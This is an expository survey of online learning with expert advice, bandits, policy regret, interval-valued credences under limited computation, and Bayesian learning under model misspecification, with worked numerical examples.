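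For N = 16 and T = 10,000, ln N is 2.77 and η is 0.047. Each term is 58.9, so the learner loses at most about 118 more than the best expert, or 0.012 per round. With a million experts, the bound rises only to 263. The bound is close to the best possible. If independent fair coin flips set each loss to 0 or 1, every learner's expected loss is 5,000, but the best of the 16 experts loses about 88 less on average. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a regret below about 88.

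The best value of η depends on T, which the learner may not know. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a regret bound of √(T ln N), here 167, for a learning rate that declines over time and does not require knowing T. If the learner knows in advance that the best expert's total loss is at most 100, Freund and Schapire's original bound limits the regret to about 26.

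Freund and Schapire also applied Hedge to repeated zero-sum games, with one expert for each of the learner's possible moves. In the long run, the learner's average loss is no higher than if it had used the minimax strategy from the start, so it gets the security of Wald's approach without having to work out that strategy. This holds even if the learner does not know the rules of the game and its opponent knows both the game and the algorithm.

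### The same algorithm as a Bayesian mixture

Suppose each expert issues probabilities and its loss is the log loss, now using natural logarithms, so it is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Then e^(−L(k)) is the probability that expert k gave to all the data so far. De Rooij and colleagues point out that if η = 1, the weights are the posterior probabilities from Bayes' rule when all experts have equal prior probability.

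The mix loss becomes −ln Σ w(k)·p(k), where p(k) is the probability that expert k gave to the outcome. This is the log loss of the Bayesian mixture's forecast, so Hoeffding's inequality is unnecessary and the term that grew with T disappears. With equal prior weights, the total regret against the best expert is at most ln N, which is 2.77 nats for 16 experts, on every sequence of any length. With unequal weights, the limit for each expert is Demski and Garrabrant's ln(1/prior weight).

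The regret stays constant because log loss rewards averaging. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives a regret bound of (ln N)/η with N experts for any exp-concave loss, meaning one where e^(−η·loss) is a concave function of the forecast. Squared error in forecasting a yes-or-no event is exp-concave with η = 1/2, so a forecaster with 16 experts never has a total regret above 5.6. A learner that must pick one option and loses 1 for each mistake has no forecast to average, and its worst-case regret grows like √T.

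Both traditions can fairly claim this result. Those who favor sharp credences can point out that the learner's entire state is one weighted average, which it updates by Bayes' rule, and that the guarantee holds even if every expert is wrong. Those who favor sets can reply that the guarantee is a worst case over all sequences, and that the proof never treats the weights as beliefs about the world. The set of all sequences is a tool here for designing a procedure, so the result does little to show what a learner should believe.

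The two traditions also differ in how the learner should act. A Bayesian who maximizes expected payoff takes the best action under the mixture, which is deterministic except when there are ties. An opponent who can compute the mixture can therefore win every round of matching pennies, even though the regret of the learner's forecasts remains small. Littlestone and Warmuth relate their deterministic algorithm to Bayes-optimal classification, and their randomized one to the Gibbs algorithm, which draws a hypothesis from the posterior and follows it. The reason to draw at random is that an opponent may be predicting the learner, although by the Bayesian's own calculation a random draw is never better than the best action and is usually worse.

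A single mixture can also produce a set of models. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* uses regret bounds to construct confidence sets, which contain the models that the data have not yet ruled out. If one of the 16 experts is the true distribution, the probability that its total log loss ever exceeds the mixture's by more than ln 20, or 3.0 nats, is at most 1/20. A learner that keeps every expert within 3.0 nats of the mixture therefore keeps the true one forever with probability at least 95 percent. The mixture is always within 2.77 nats of the best expert, so every expert in the set is within 5.8 nats of the best. If none of the experts is true, the regret bound still holds, but the 95 percent guarantee no longer applies.

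### Seeing only the result of one's own choice

Hedge requires the loss of every expert in each round. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the learner chooses one of k arms and sees only that arm's loss. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire adapted exponential weights to this problem in the 1990s with an algorithm called EXP3.

EXP3 draws an arm at random, divides the observed loss by the probability of drawing that arm, and records a loss of zero for every other arm. If an arm has probability 0.1 and would lose 0.6, EXP3 records 6 one time in ten and 0 the other nine times, which averages to 0.6. Randomizing therefore also makes the estimates correct on average, but the estimates for rarely chosen arms are very noisy.

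Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give a regret bound for EXP3 of √(7Tk ln k) against the best fixed arm, where k is the number of arms and T the number of rounds. For 16 arms and 10,000 rounds this is about 1,760, roughly 15 times the bound for a learner that sees all the losses. The number of arms matters much more than it does for that learner, because the square root contains k as well as ln k. With a million arms, the bound is uninformative until about 97 million rounds have passed, because until then it is larger than T, which regret can never exceed.

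### Opponents who react

An oblivious adversary may know the learner's algorithm but ignores the learner's choices, so it can fix every round's losses in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses losses based on the learner's past actions. The regret bounds for Hedge and EXP3 hold against both, but Arora and colleagues argue that these bounds lose much of their meaning against an adaptive adversary. Ordinary regret compares the learner with a fixed action while holding the adversary's behavior constant, but the adversary would have behaved differently if the learner had taken that action throughout.

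Fudenberg and Levine had illustrated this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the learner loses 0.2 in a round if both players cooperate, 0.8 if both defect, nothing if only the learner defects, and 1 if only the other player defects. The other player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. Policy regret, as Arora and colleagues define it, compares the learner's total loss with what it would have lost if it had played the best fixed action from the beginning and the adversary had reacted to that action.

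| Learner's strategy over 10,000 rounds | Total loss | Ordinary regret against the best fixed action | Policy regret against the best fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 7,999 | 0 | 5,999 |
| Always cooperate | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

A learner that minimizes ordinary regret will defect, because defecting is better in each round if the opponent's move is held constant. It ends up losing four times as much as a learner that cooperates. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, and in this game it doesn't.

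Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. With k possible actions, at least one has a probability of 1/k or more of being the learner's first choice. The adversary picks such an action and sets the loss in every later round to 1 if the learner began with it, and to 0 otherwise. The learner cannot discover this before making its first choice. Over T rounds, its expected policy regret is at least (T − 1)/k, although its ordinary regret is zero.

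A learner can bound its policy regret if the adversary's losses depend only on the current action and the previous m actions. Arora and colleagues group the rounds into batches, repeat one action throughout each batch, and give an ordinary bandit algorithm the batch's average loss. Only the losses in the first m rounds of a batch can depend on actions from earlier batches. The remaining losses are the same as if the learner had always played the current action. With EXP3 and the right batch length, the policy regret is at most about (m + 1)(7k ln k)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

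Tit-for-tat has a memory of one round. Over a million rounds of the game above, the learner would use batches of about 47 rounds, and its expected policy regret would be at most about 42,700. Each round of defection eventually adds 0.6 more loss than cooperating, so the learner must on average cooperate in at least 93 percent of the rounds. This is better than always defecting. But against an adversary that remembers a thousand rounds, the bound is too loose to be useful for the first ten billion rounds or so, and people and institutions often remember more than a thousand rounds.

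### Weak comparisons and large classes

Every guarantee so far depends on the list of experts. Fudenberg and Levine note that if the outcomes in matching pennies alternate, a learner that competes only with "always heads" and "always tails" needs to win only half the rounds. They strengthen the comparison by sorting rounds into categories, for instance by the previous outcome, and requiring the learner to do well within each category. The learner then wins almost every round against the alternating sequence. The number of categories has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because if every round had its own category, the learner would have to match someone who knew all the outcomes in advance.

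A longer list of experts also makes the comparison more demanding, but it raises the regret bound surprisingly little if the learner sees all the losses. With 2^100 experts, the bound for exponential weights over 10,000 rounds is only 589. But the plain algorithm must update about 10^30 weights in every round. Littlestone and Warmuth had already observed that the pool must be much smaller to keep the computation feasible than to keep the number of mistakes low.

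The distinction between data and computation also matters in supervised learning, where the learner sees labeled examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) describes the theory of how much data this requires as more or less complete. For yes-or-no labels and any distribution, a learner can compete with the best predictor in a class if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that predictors in the class can label in every possible way. When it is finite, choosing the predictor with the fewest errors on the sample is close to optimal.

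Kosoy and Pathak (2026) report in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that many natural problems are computationally easy in the realizable case, where some available predictor makes no errors, but intractable in the agnostic case, where there may be no such predictor. For example, if a plane perfectly separates two kinds of points, linear programming finds it quickly. But Amit Daniely showed in 2016, under an assumption about computational hardness, that if the best plane makes even a few errors, no efficient algorithm can reliably do much better than guessing.

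For bandits, Kosoy and Pathak point out that competing with an infinite class of policies is impossible, and that the regret for a finite class grows with the square root of its size. This square-root growth applies when each policy is a separate arm. If many policies choose among the same few arms, one pull gives information about all the policies that would have chosen that arm. EXP4, an extension of EXP3, then has a regret that depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm.

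In reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next, even the amount of data needed becomes a serious obstacle. For example, a lock that opens after the right sequence of 30 binary choices has about a billion possible sequences. A learner that only finds out whether the lock opened will need about half a billion attempts on average. If it could see after each attempt how every sequence would have done, exponential weights would keep its regret below 323 over 10,000 attempts. The difficulty therefore comes from having to explore, not from the number of sequences.

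In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) measure this difficulty by a policy class's spanning capacity, which is roughly the largest number of distinct situations that its policies can lead to at any one step, in the worst possible environment. If the learner can query a simulator about any action in any situation, it can do nearly as well as the best policy in the class exactly when the spanning capacity is bounded. If it can only act and observe, bounded spanning capacity is not enough, since for at least one such class the number of attempts needed grows faster than any polynomial.

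Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether easier access to the environment would help. They considered one learner that can return to any situation it has already seen, and another that can start from a distribution covering the important situations well. They proved that either learner can need an infeasible amount of data to compete with the best policy in a class, even in environments that a suitable starting distribution would cover well. But they found an algorithm for a learner with both kinds of access, if a small number of hidden states generates everything it observes and the starting distribution meets a stronger condition.

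Kosoy and Pathak use results like these to argue for robust bandits, in which the learner competes with the payoff that a true but incomplete hypothesis guarantees. The evidence from reinforcement learning only partly supports their argument. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that the learner that can return to earlier situations fails even if its class of policies contains the optimal one, so some of the difficulty comes from having only a list of policies to work with.

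## Unfinished computation and interval-valued credences, 1962 to today

Exponential weights can compete with 2^100 experts with little extra regret, but no computer could finish the updates. A Bayesian with one large and entirely correct model has the same problem. The model fixes every probability, but the Bayesian has to act before it has worked them out. It could report what it has established so far, which is often a lower and an upper bound. If those bounds count as its belief, it has an interval-valued credence, the simplest kind of credal set.

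Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have worked out several ways to get such bounds. It is harder to show that the bounds are what the reasoner should believe.

### Good, Hacking and Walley on limited reasoners

In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good published the paper *Subjective Probability as the Measure of a Non-measurable Set*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes the "black box" picture of belief that readers usually find in it. In this picture, a person has a precise probability function but can access only the comparisons it makes between events. Suppose someone judges rain tomorrow more likely than two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, but less likely than heads in one toss. Their probability of rain is then between 1/4 and 1/2, and further comparisons can narrow the range.

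On this reading, the interval shows how far the person has got in finding a single number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Good thought this number existed. He may have meant it only as a device for calculation. He also wrote that it is often convenient to forget the inequalities and use precise estimates.

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking took up a different limitation, that people have not drawn all the consequences of what they believe. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Under the laws of probability, a consequence is at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure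 of the true digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Hacking's remedy was to let an implication constrain people's probabilities only once they know of it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what probability people should give the claim about the digit before then. The remedy also gives no particular support to sets, since it allows people to give the claim a probability of exactly 0.1, as well as other values.

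Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* did the most to establish a general theory of sets of probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley thought that most models using such sets capture only part of a person's dispositions to bet. For example, a questioner with little time might learn only that someone would pay 20 cents, but not 60, for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. This puts the person's probability of rain between 0.2 and 0.6, and another hour of questions might narrow it to a single number. Walley insisted on distinguishing cases like this, where a correct probability exists but nobody has found it yet, from cases where no correct probability exists.

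### Intervals from incomplete premises

Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, showed how the probabilities of some sentences limit the probabilities of others. Suppose a medical program gives probability 0.7 to "the patient has an infection" and 0.8 to the rule "if the patient has an infection, the patient has a fever". As in ordinary logic, the rule is false only if the patient has an infection without a fever. There are four kinds of possible world, because infection and fever can each be present or absent.

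| Infection | Rule | Fever | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | True | Yes | 0.5 |
| Yes | False | No | 0.2 |
| No | True | Yes | Between 0 and 0.3 |
| No | True | No | The rest of the 0.3 |

The second row is the case where the rule fails, so it has probability 0.2. Infection has probability 0.7, so the first row has the other 0.5. The premises don't determine how the last two rows divide the remaining 0.3, so the probability of fever can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. In general, if P has probability p and "if P then Q" has probability r, then the probability of Q is between p + r − 1 and r.

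The same method works for larger problems. The probability of each sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true, so every premise gives a linear equation. Finding the largest and smallest probabilities that another sentence can have is then a linear programming problem. But with L sentences there can be 2^L kinds of world, which is 4,096 for 12 sentences and about a trillion for 40. Nilsson expected most real problems to be too large to solve directly. Snow (2013) lets a sentence's value be "don't care" as well as true or false, which often dramatically reduces the number of variables without changing the solutions. Still, the general problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

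The interval from 0.5 to 0.8 is wide because nobody has said how common fever is without infection. The calculation is complete, so more computing power would not narrow it. Nilsson interpreted the gap between the bounds as a measure of ignorance. Someone with good evidence that a treatment works in half of all cases has a probability of 1/2, while someone with no justified beliefs about it has bounds of 0 and 1. This argument for intervals rests on a lack of evidence, so it would apply equally to a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

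When a problem is too large to compute in full, the result depends on what the reasoner leaves out. Ignoring premises is safe because the bounds stay correct, even if they are wider than necessary. For example, if the medical program ignores the probability of infection and uses only the rule, it finds that fever has a probability between 0 and 0.8. Ignoring possibilities can make the bounds too narrow. If the program overlooks the worlds in which there is a fever without an infection, it concludes that the probability is exactly 0.5, which the premises do not justify.

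Nilsson's own shortcut for large problems keeps only the worlds that best match the stated probabilities, so it has the second risk. Nilsson expected its accuracy to decline gradually but had not tested the shortcut on large examples.

Nilsson's method is the one best known for producing intervals, but he also gave two ways to choose a single probability. One uses a geometric approximation, and the other picks the distribution with the highest entropy, which here divides the unassigned 0.3 equally between the last two rows. Both give fever a probability of 0.65, the middle of the interval.

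### Stopping a calculation early

In bounded conditioning, unlike in probabilistic logic, the interval comes from unfinished computation. *Bounded Conditioning*, a 1989 paper (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 2013), developed the method for belief networks, also called Bayesian networks. A belief network represents uncertain facts as nodes and uses arrows to show which facts depend directly on which others. Exact inference in these networks is NP-hard in general, but fast if the network has no loops.

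The method therefore selects a few nodes whose values, once fixed, break every loop. Each combination of values for these nodes is a context, and within a context the calculation is easy. The posterior probability of a hypothesis H is its average probability over all the contexts, weighted by each context's posterior probability.

A reasoner that runs out of time will have solved only some of the contexts. In each of the others, the probability of H is somewhere between 0 and 1, so setting all of these probabilities to 0 gives a lower bound on the answer, and setting them all to 1 gives an upper bound. The reasoner starts with the contexts that have the most weight, as in this example with four contexts.

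| Latest context solved | Weight of the context | Probability of H in it | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

After solving A and B, the reasoner has found a weight of 0.3 for H and 0.5 against it, and 0.2 is unexplored. The posterior for H therefore lies between 0.3, if none of the unexplored weight favors H, and 0.5, if all of it does. The width of this interval always equals the unexplored weight. Solving C narrows the interval to a width of 0.08, and solving D leaves a single number.

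Horvitz and colleagues wanted the bounds in order to decide when to stop. If a doctor should treat a patient only when the probability of H exceeds 0.6, the answer is already clear after A and B. If the threshold is 0.45, even three contexts are not enough.

How quickly the interval narrows depends on how unequal the weights are. Fixing 15 yes-or-no nodes gives 32,768 contexts. If all have equal weight, solving 15 percent of them leaves an interval 0.85 wide. If each node instead takes one of its values with probability 0.75, independently of the others, solving the heaviest 15 percent leaves an interval 0.15 wide. Horvitz and colleagues also tried the method on a 37-node network about patients in intensive care. One choice of nodes gave 108 contexts, which took about five seconds each, or nine minutes in total. The interval shrank roughly exponentially, so a small part of the work removed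 most of the uncertainty.

These figures assume that the reasoner knows the weights. If new evidence arrives before it has finished processing the old, it has to put bounds on the weights as well. Suppose that after examining A and B it makes an observation that had a probability of only 0.1 in both contexts, whether or not H is true. Before rescaling, the explored weights fall from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.03 and 0.05. The observation might have been certain in the unexplored contexts, which would then keep their full weight of 0.2. In that case the posterior probability of H could be as low as 0.03/0.28 or as high as 0.23/0.28, so the interval grows from [0.3, 0.5] to [0.11, 0.82]. The wider interval is reasonable because a surprising observation suggests that the reasoner has been examining the wrong contexts.

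Bounded conditioning is for a reasoner that has the right model but lacks the time to finish computing with it, so it does not address misspecification. Its bounds contain the answer that a complete calculation on the network would give. If the network leaves out a disease, that answer may be badly wrong, and the interval will not show it.

### Uncertainty about arithmetic

In pure mathematics, a reasoner lacks only computation. The statistician Leonard Savage asked how a theory of probability could represent someone who learns just by thinking or calculating. In 2004, Haim Gaifman answered that probabilities need to be coherent only locally. At any time a person is considering a limited collection of statements and can make only some of the inferences that connect them, and the probabilities have to respect only those inferences. Each statement still gets a single probability, which can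 change with the context or after further reasoning. Gaifman's person uses one context at a time and bets according to the probability in that context, although someone could collect the probabilities from different contexts into a set.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, return to a proposal they published in 2012. It builds on a betting game devised by Bruno de Finetti, in which a person names a price for a quantity and an opponent decides whether the person must buy or sell at that price. Many prices avoid a sure loss when the quantity depends on tomorrow's weather, but when it is a mathematical constant, only its correct value does.

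Suppose the person sets a price of 0.1 for a ticket that pays 1 if some distant digit of π is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the opponent makes the person buy the ticket, for a certain loss of 0.1. If it is a 7, the opponent makes the person sell the ticket, for a certain loss of 0.9.

One earlier reply to Savage was to stop requiring people to have probabilities for every logical combination of the statements they consider. I. J. Good suggested another, in which an assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge", keeps some information from the statistician. If the stooge hides the fact that the unknown number is a digit of π, the statistician can treat it like any other unknown, but only by disregarding relevant evidence. Seidenfeld and colleagues propose accepting that the person is incoherent and measuring how incoherent they are. Their rate of incoherence is the sure loss that an opponent could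 impose, relative to the size of the bets. Calculation is then worthwhile because it can lower the rate.

This does not require sets of probabilities either, and a set would help little in the example. A person with an interval can offer to buy the ticket at the lower bound and sell it at the upper one. But the ticket is worth 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it is not. An opponent who knows the digit can exploit any lower bound above 0 if it is not a 7, and any upper bound below 1 if it is. Until the person works out the digit, the only safe interval is [0, 1], which amounts to refusing to bet. Bounded conditioning can give narrower safe intervals only because its finished calculation yields a probability between 0 and 1.

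Other theories of mathematical uncertainty also use single numbers. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproven statements by combining probability with the theory of algorithms, and argues that such bets are partly subjective. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction produces single probabilities that no efficient betting strategy can exploit indefinitely.

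### From a bound to a belief

A provable bound can be much weaker than a sensible belief. Before anyone tests a random 100-digit number, the only provable bounds on the truth value of "this number is prime" are 0 and 1. But about one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so a probability of 0.004 is reasonable. If the number turns out not to be divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the reasonable probability rises to about 0.016, while the bounds stay at 0 and 1. Someone who used these bounds as a credence would therefore learn nothing from the divisions.

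The same point applies to computing time in the network with 32,768 equally weighted contexts. After solving 1,000 of them, a reasoner that wants certainty has an interval 0.97 wide. If it picks those 1,000 contexts at random and averages the results, its estimate will be within about 0.03 of the right answer at least 19 times in 20. Random sampling gives up a little certainty for much more precision, which is enough for most decisions. It works less well when the weights are unknown or a few rare contexts matter greatly.

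There is also a philosophical objection to treating the bounds as a credal set. Isaac Levi distinguished beliefs that a person has only imperfectly identified from beliefs that remain indeterminate after perfect reflection, and defended sets for the second kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Katie Steele that this distinction affects which choices are rational. If one distribution in the set is correct and the person doesn't know which, rational choices must fit some single member of the set. The common choices in Ellsberg's urn problem fit none, so imperfect knowledge of one's own probabilities cannot justify them. An unfinished calculation seems to be a case of such imperfect knowledge, because completing it would give one number.

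Mark Kaplan, who defends sets, objected in 1983 to the demand for exact preferences because exactness, even as an ideal, can misrepresent the evidence. His objection was not that humans are unable to have such preferences.

The case for bounds is stronger when an opponent has computed more than the reasoner. Suppose the reasoner has solved contexts A and B, has no time left, and can buy or sell a ticket at 0.4 that pays 1 if H is true. With the interval [0.3, 0.5], both trades have a lower expectation of −0.1, so a reasoner following the maximin rule declines both. A reasoner that assumes the unexplored contexts resemble the explored ones would estimate the probability of H at 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and sell, expecting to gain 0.025.

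Selling is sensible if the partner knows no more than the reasoner. If the reasoner's estimates are right on average over many such cases, it will earn money that it would have missed by following the maximin rule. But a partner who had finished the calculation would know that the probability is 0.43 and would buy. Such a partner trades only when the reasoner stands to lose, so declining is the better policy.

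This does not settle the matter in favor of sets, because a reasoner with a sharp credence can treat the partner's willingness to trade as evidence. But it then needs a model of what the partner knows and wants, which may be harder to produce than the rest of the calculation. The interval protects the reasoner without such a model. Here it is a tool for cautious betting, which the reasoner can use while still regarding 0.375 as its best estimate.

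### The cost of computing with sets

A set of distributions can also require more computation than a single one. In a credal network, each node has credal sets where a belief network has exact probabilities. To compute the lower bound on H, the reasoner must choose one distribution from each set so that H is as improbable as possible. Checking the corners of each set is enough, but the best choice at one node can depend on the choices at others. With 30 sets of two corners each, there are about a billion combinations.

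Cassio de Campos and Fabio Cozman proved in 2005 that finding these bounds is NP-hard even in networks without loops, where inference with exact probabilities is fast. When loops are allowed, exact inference with single distributions is already about as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. A credal network adds a search over combinations of distributions, and checking one combination can require such a count.

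Inference in loop-free credal networks can be done efficiently when every variable has only two values, because each node then only has to pass an interval to its neighbors. But Denis Mauá and colleagues showed in 2014 that a single variable with three values can make inference NP-hard, even in a tree. Hardness results also exist for robust bandits, which combine credal sets with learning.

These results are awkward for anyone who uses sets because they lack computing power. If a reasoner cannot finish a calculation with one distribution, repeating it for many will usually not help. However, the results concern worst cases, and approximate inference with a single distribution is also NP-hard in the worst case.

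Some sets also take hardly more computation than a single model. For Huber's contamination neighborhood, the lower expectation of a quantity is (1 − ε) times its expected value under the central model, plus ε times its lowest possible value. For the bet on blood group A against O, this is 2/3 × (−1/4) + 1/3 × (−1) = −1/2, as before. Credal networks take a lot of computation because they have many separate sets whose worst cases interact.

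## What Bayesian learning does when every model is wrong, 1966 to 2026

If a Bayesian learner's hypothesis class leaves out the truth, more computing time cannot add it. The learner still updates by Bayes' rule and usually still grows confident in one of its hypotheses. Since the 1960s, statisticians have worked out which hypothesis that is, when it is good enough, and how to change the update when it is not.

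### The closest wrong hypothesis

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) dropped the usual assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. For independent observations from one source, and under some regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This divergence is the expected extra log loss per observation from forecasting with the hypothesis instead of the true distribution.

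Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.7, and starts by giving them equal weight. The divergence from the truth is 0.020 nats for 0.4 and 0.087 nats for 0.7. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.4 by 4/7, and each tail doubles them. On average, the logarithm of the odds grows by 0.067 per flip, which is the difference between the two divergences. After 200 flips, half of them heads, the odds are about 630,000 to 1 in favor of 0.4, even though it is false. About 7 percent of 200-flip runs contain at least 111 heads, which leads the learner to favor 0.7 instead. This outcome becomes rarer as the number of flips grows.

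If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) considers a fair coin and two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds favor one of two equally bad hypotheses by around 4^100 to 1. With more flips, the favored hypothesis keeps changing. Ziheng Yang conjectured in 2007 that this effect explains why Bayesian methods are often too sure of a particular evolutionary tree.

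Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters. In their results, the posterior's rate of convergence depends on the size of the model class and on how much prior weight lies near the hypotheses closest to the true distribution.

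### When the closest hypothesis is good enough

The learner that has settled on 0.4 predicts the next flip almost as well as anyone can, losing only 0.020 nats per flip more than a forecaster who knows the coin is fair. The huge odds don't make these predictions worse, because they only mean that 0.4 is a better approximation than 0.7.

They do harm if the learner has to forecast many flips at once. For the next 1,000 flips, it expects about 400 heads, with a standard deviation of 15. It gives 500 or more heads a probability of about 1 in 630,000, nearly all of it from the small weight left on 0.7. The true probability is slightly over one half.

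The learner can also lose money on single flips. Suppose it can buy or sell a ticket for 0.55 that pays 1 if the coin lands tails. It believes that tails has probability 0.6, so it buys and loses 0.05 per flip on average. Someone certain that heads has probability 0.7 would value the ticket at 0.3, sell it, and gain 0.05 per flip on average. The hypothesis further from the truth leads to the better bet. The learner goes wrong only at prices between 0.5 and 0.6, but an opponent who sets the price can keep it in that range. As in matching pennies, the log-loss bound for mixtures covers the learner's forecasts but not its bets.

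### Classifiers that are lucky so far

Bayesian learning finds whichever of two wrong hypotheses is closer to the truth. But Grünwald and Langford (2007) proved in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* that it can fail to find the closest hypothesis when there are infinitely many, no matter how much data is available.

The learner has to guess a label, 0 or 1, for each example, and it has an infinite list of classifiers to choose from. Suppose the first classifier is wrong 20 percent of the time and each of the others is wrong 30 percent of the time. On "hard" examples, which are 60 percent of the data, each of the others guesses independently at random. On easy examples, all the others are correct.

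Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so the learner treats each classifier as a model whose unknown error rate is the same for every input. This is a common way to turn classifiers into probability models, but here it makes every model false, because the label is certain whenever all the other classifiers agree. A model with a constant error rate cannot represent that.

Among 1,000 examples, about 600 are hard. A given bad classifier guesses all of them correctly with probability 2^−600, so one of the first 2^600 or so has probably made no mistakes yet. If prior weights fall slowly along the list, that classifier's prior weight puts it a little over 600 bits behind the good classifier. The good classifier has made about 200 mistakes, which give it a log loss of about 722 bits. The lucky classifier therefore has the higher posterior weight, by roughly 100 bits, although it will get 30 percent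 of new examples wrong. As data accumulate, it makes mistakes and another lucky classifier from further down the list takes its place.

If the best classifier errs 20 percent of the time, a learner that follows the classifier with the highest posterior probability can have a long-run error rate arbitrarily close to 36.1 percent. A full Bayesian learner, which takes a weighted vote over all the classifiers, can have one arbitrarily close to 25.9 percent, and Grünwald and Langford suspect that its worst case is as bad as the first learner's. Putting 99 percent of the prior weight on the best classifier would not prevent this.

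They also use the log-loss bound to derive an upper limit on the full Bayesian's error rate. Whenever the full Bayesian guesses wrong, it has given the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit. In the long run its log loss is at most 0.722 bits per example, so it is wrong at most 72.2 percent of the time, which is a weaker guarantee than the 50 percent error rate expected from tossing a coin.

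A simple non-Bayesian rule avoids the failure with the same prior. It chooses the classifier c with the smallest value of

observed error rate + √((ln(1/prior weight of c) + ln m)/(2m)),

where m is the number of examples. After 1,000 examples this is about 0.46 for the lucky classifier and, if the good classifier has half the prior weight, 0.26 for the good one. For every source of independent examples, the rule's error rate approaches that of the best classifier on the list.

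In an earlier version of the paper, Grünwald and Langford answer the objection that Bayes' rule was not designed for false models. They reply that people use it on false models all the time, since they rarely know how the noise depends on the input. But they concede that Bayesians have mostly applied this conversion to classifiers with real-valued output, while the classifiers in the paper output only 0 or 1. The failure also requires a class with infinite VC dimension, so a learner can avoid it by using a class with finite VC dimension.

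### Regression with uneven noise

The journal version of the regression paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), reports a similar failure in linear regression, one of the most common models in statistics. Half the data points, chosen at random, have every input and the output set to zero. For the others, the inputs are standard normal, and the output is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs plus noise with variance 1/20. The learner averages over 51 linear models, which use the first 0, 1, 2, ..., 50 inputs. All the models assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. This is their only mistake, since the model with four inputs contains the correct regression line.

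If the noise really has constant variance, Bayesian averaging works very well. If the noise is uneven, the posterior moves to models with more and more inputs, and these models fit the noise. Over the first 100 data points, the average squared error is about three times that of the best model. The learner then slowly recovers, but it takes much longer with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs, though they have not proved this.

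The zeros ought to help, since these easy points lie exactly on the correct line, and the data contain no outliers of the kind Huber's methods guard against. The authors call their choice of data "evil", and the effect is smaller if the easy points have a little noise. With one standard prior from the literature, Bayesian averaging did quite well until the authors increased the share of easy points. The experiments show what can happen in a simple problem, but not how often it happens. In 2016 Rianne de Heide found several real data sets on which a repaired version of Bayesian regression did substantially better than the ordinary one.

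### Good mixtures of bad models

The learner had a high squared error but a lower log loss than the best single model. For a single linear model with a fixed noise variance, a lower expected log loss always means a lower squared error. The learner is an exception because it forecasts with an average of many overfitted models. These models agree when the inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere, so their average is confident at zero, where half the data lie, and less confident elsewhere. None of the models can vary its confidence this way. The average reduces log loss at zero by more than its bad predictions increase it elsewhere.

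Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if some mixture of the models is closer to the truth than any single model. The coin is a small example, since mixing two parts of 0.4 with one part of 0.7 gives exactly 0.5. With only two hypotheses, the learner soon gives up the mixture and settles on 0.4. The regression problem has so many overfitted models that when the data rule some out, others replace them. The posterior can then stay concentrated on bad models for a long time while its average forecasts remain excellent.

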